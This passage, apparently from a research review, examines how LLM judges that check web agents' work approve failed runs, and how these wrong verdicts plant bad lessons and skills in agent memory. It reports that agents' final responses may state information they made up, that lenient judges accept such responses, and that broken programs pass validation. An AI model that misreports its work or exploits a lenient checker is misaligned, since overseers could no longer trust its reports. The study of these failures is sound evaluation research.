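In a second test, the judge checked the agent's work during the run and sent it back with comments if the task seemed incomplete. Without a judge, the agent solved 45% of VisualWebArena tasks. The ordinary judge raised this to only 46% and used 1.5 times as many tokens overall. It approved failed work on 30% of the tasks, so the agent got no chance to correct those runs. With SGV, the agent solved 54%, using 2.2 times as many tokens as it did without a judge. On OSWorld, the success rate was 22% without a judge, 24% with the ordinary one and 27% with SGV.

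These results show that a lenient judge can remove most of the benefit of feedback, but they don't isolate the effect of deference. The judges never saw the agent's step-by-step explanations, though they could read its closing message. The experiments also didn't update the agent's weights, so they can't show how the judges' errors would affect training.

### Failed runs in an agent's memory

Some web agents save lessons from earlier tasks and read them on similar tasks. If a judge decides which runs succeeded, a failed run that the judge passes can become advice for later tasks. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) examined how often this happens on WebArena by comparing the judges' verdicts with the benchmark's own tests.

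The study covers two such memories. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) writes general instructions based on the runs that the judge passes. ReasoningBank stores lessons from every run and labels each run a success or a failure according to the judge's verdict. The last two columns are derived from the published counts for ReasoningBank.

| Agent's model and website | AWM: workflows from failed runs | ReasoningBank: "successes" that had failed | Failed runs passed (calculated) | Successful runs passed (calculated) |
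|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Shopping | 49.5% | 52.9% | 48% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Reddit | 10.9% | 30.2% | 15% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Admin | 42.1% | 42.6% | 39% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Shopping | 52.3% | 59.5% | 29% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Reddit | 19.1% | 60.0% | 14% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Admin | 42.0% | 48.1% | 25% | 52% |

On the shopping site with Gemini 3 Flash, ReasoningBank's judge approved failed runs almost as often as successful ones, so its labels carried very little information about which runs had succeeded. It also labelled many successful runs as failures, and 41% of the runs that ReasoningBank used to draw lessons from failure had passed the benchmark's tests.

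In the two Reddit rows, the judge's precision depends on the agent. The judge passed about 15% of failed runs for both agents, but failed runs made up 30% of the runs it passed with Gemini 3 Flash and 60% with GPT-5.4-mini. The share was higher with GPT-5.4-mini because that agent succeeded less often and the judge recognised fewer of its successes.

WebArena's tests reject some good runs, so the true shares of failed runs in memory are probably lower than the table shows. But a bad entry can do more harm than a single wrong verdict, because the agent may retrieve the entry for many later tasks. Agents using ReasoningBank referred to stored lessons 8 to 12 times per task on average. AWM removes a new workflow if it duplicates an old one but does not check whether either is correct.

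Hajimiri and colleagues attribute the judges' errors to their input, which is the agent's reasoning and final response and, in some configurations, the last page. A judge with this input often cannot tell whether the agent saw the information it reports or made it up, and they argue that a stronger model would face the same problem. Deference seems most likely in this setting, but they did not rerun the judges without the agent's text, so some of the errors may come from the missing pages or from general leniency. Andrade and colleagues' results show that giving the judge every page would not be enough to fix the problem.

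In a third system, Agent Skill Induction, a bad entry can get into memory even when the verdict is correct. The system writes small programs from successful runs and tests each one by having the agent use it on a task. The verdict depends only on whether the agent completes the task, so a run can pass even if the program doesn't work. On the shopping site with GPT-5.4-mini, the program failed at the first step in 72% of these tests. In over half of those cases, the agent finished the task by other means, the run passed, and the system saved the program.

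The effect of these entries on success is harder to establish. Hajimiri and colleagues' main comparison gives the agent without memory 15 steps and the agents with memory 10, so it doesn't isolate the effect of memory. They also report results for a 10-step agent without memory, which allows a closer comparison with AWM. With Gemini 3 Flash, AWM lowered the success rate from 45.8% to 41.2% on the shopping site, where about half of its workflows came from failed runs. It lowered the rate from 48.7% to 47.4% on the Admin site, where 42% came from failed runs, and raised it from 45.3% to 47.5% on Reddit, where 11% did. AWM did worse where more of its workflows came from failed runs, as one would expect if bad entries did the harm, but three websites are too few to rule out other causes. Many of the workflows were also too general to be useful. One was to sort products by rating and click the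 first result, and the agent bought the wrong product because the user had also set a price condition.
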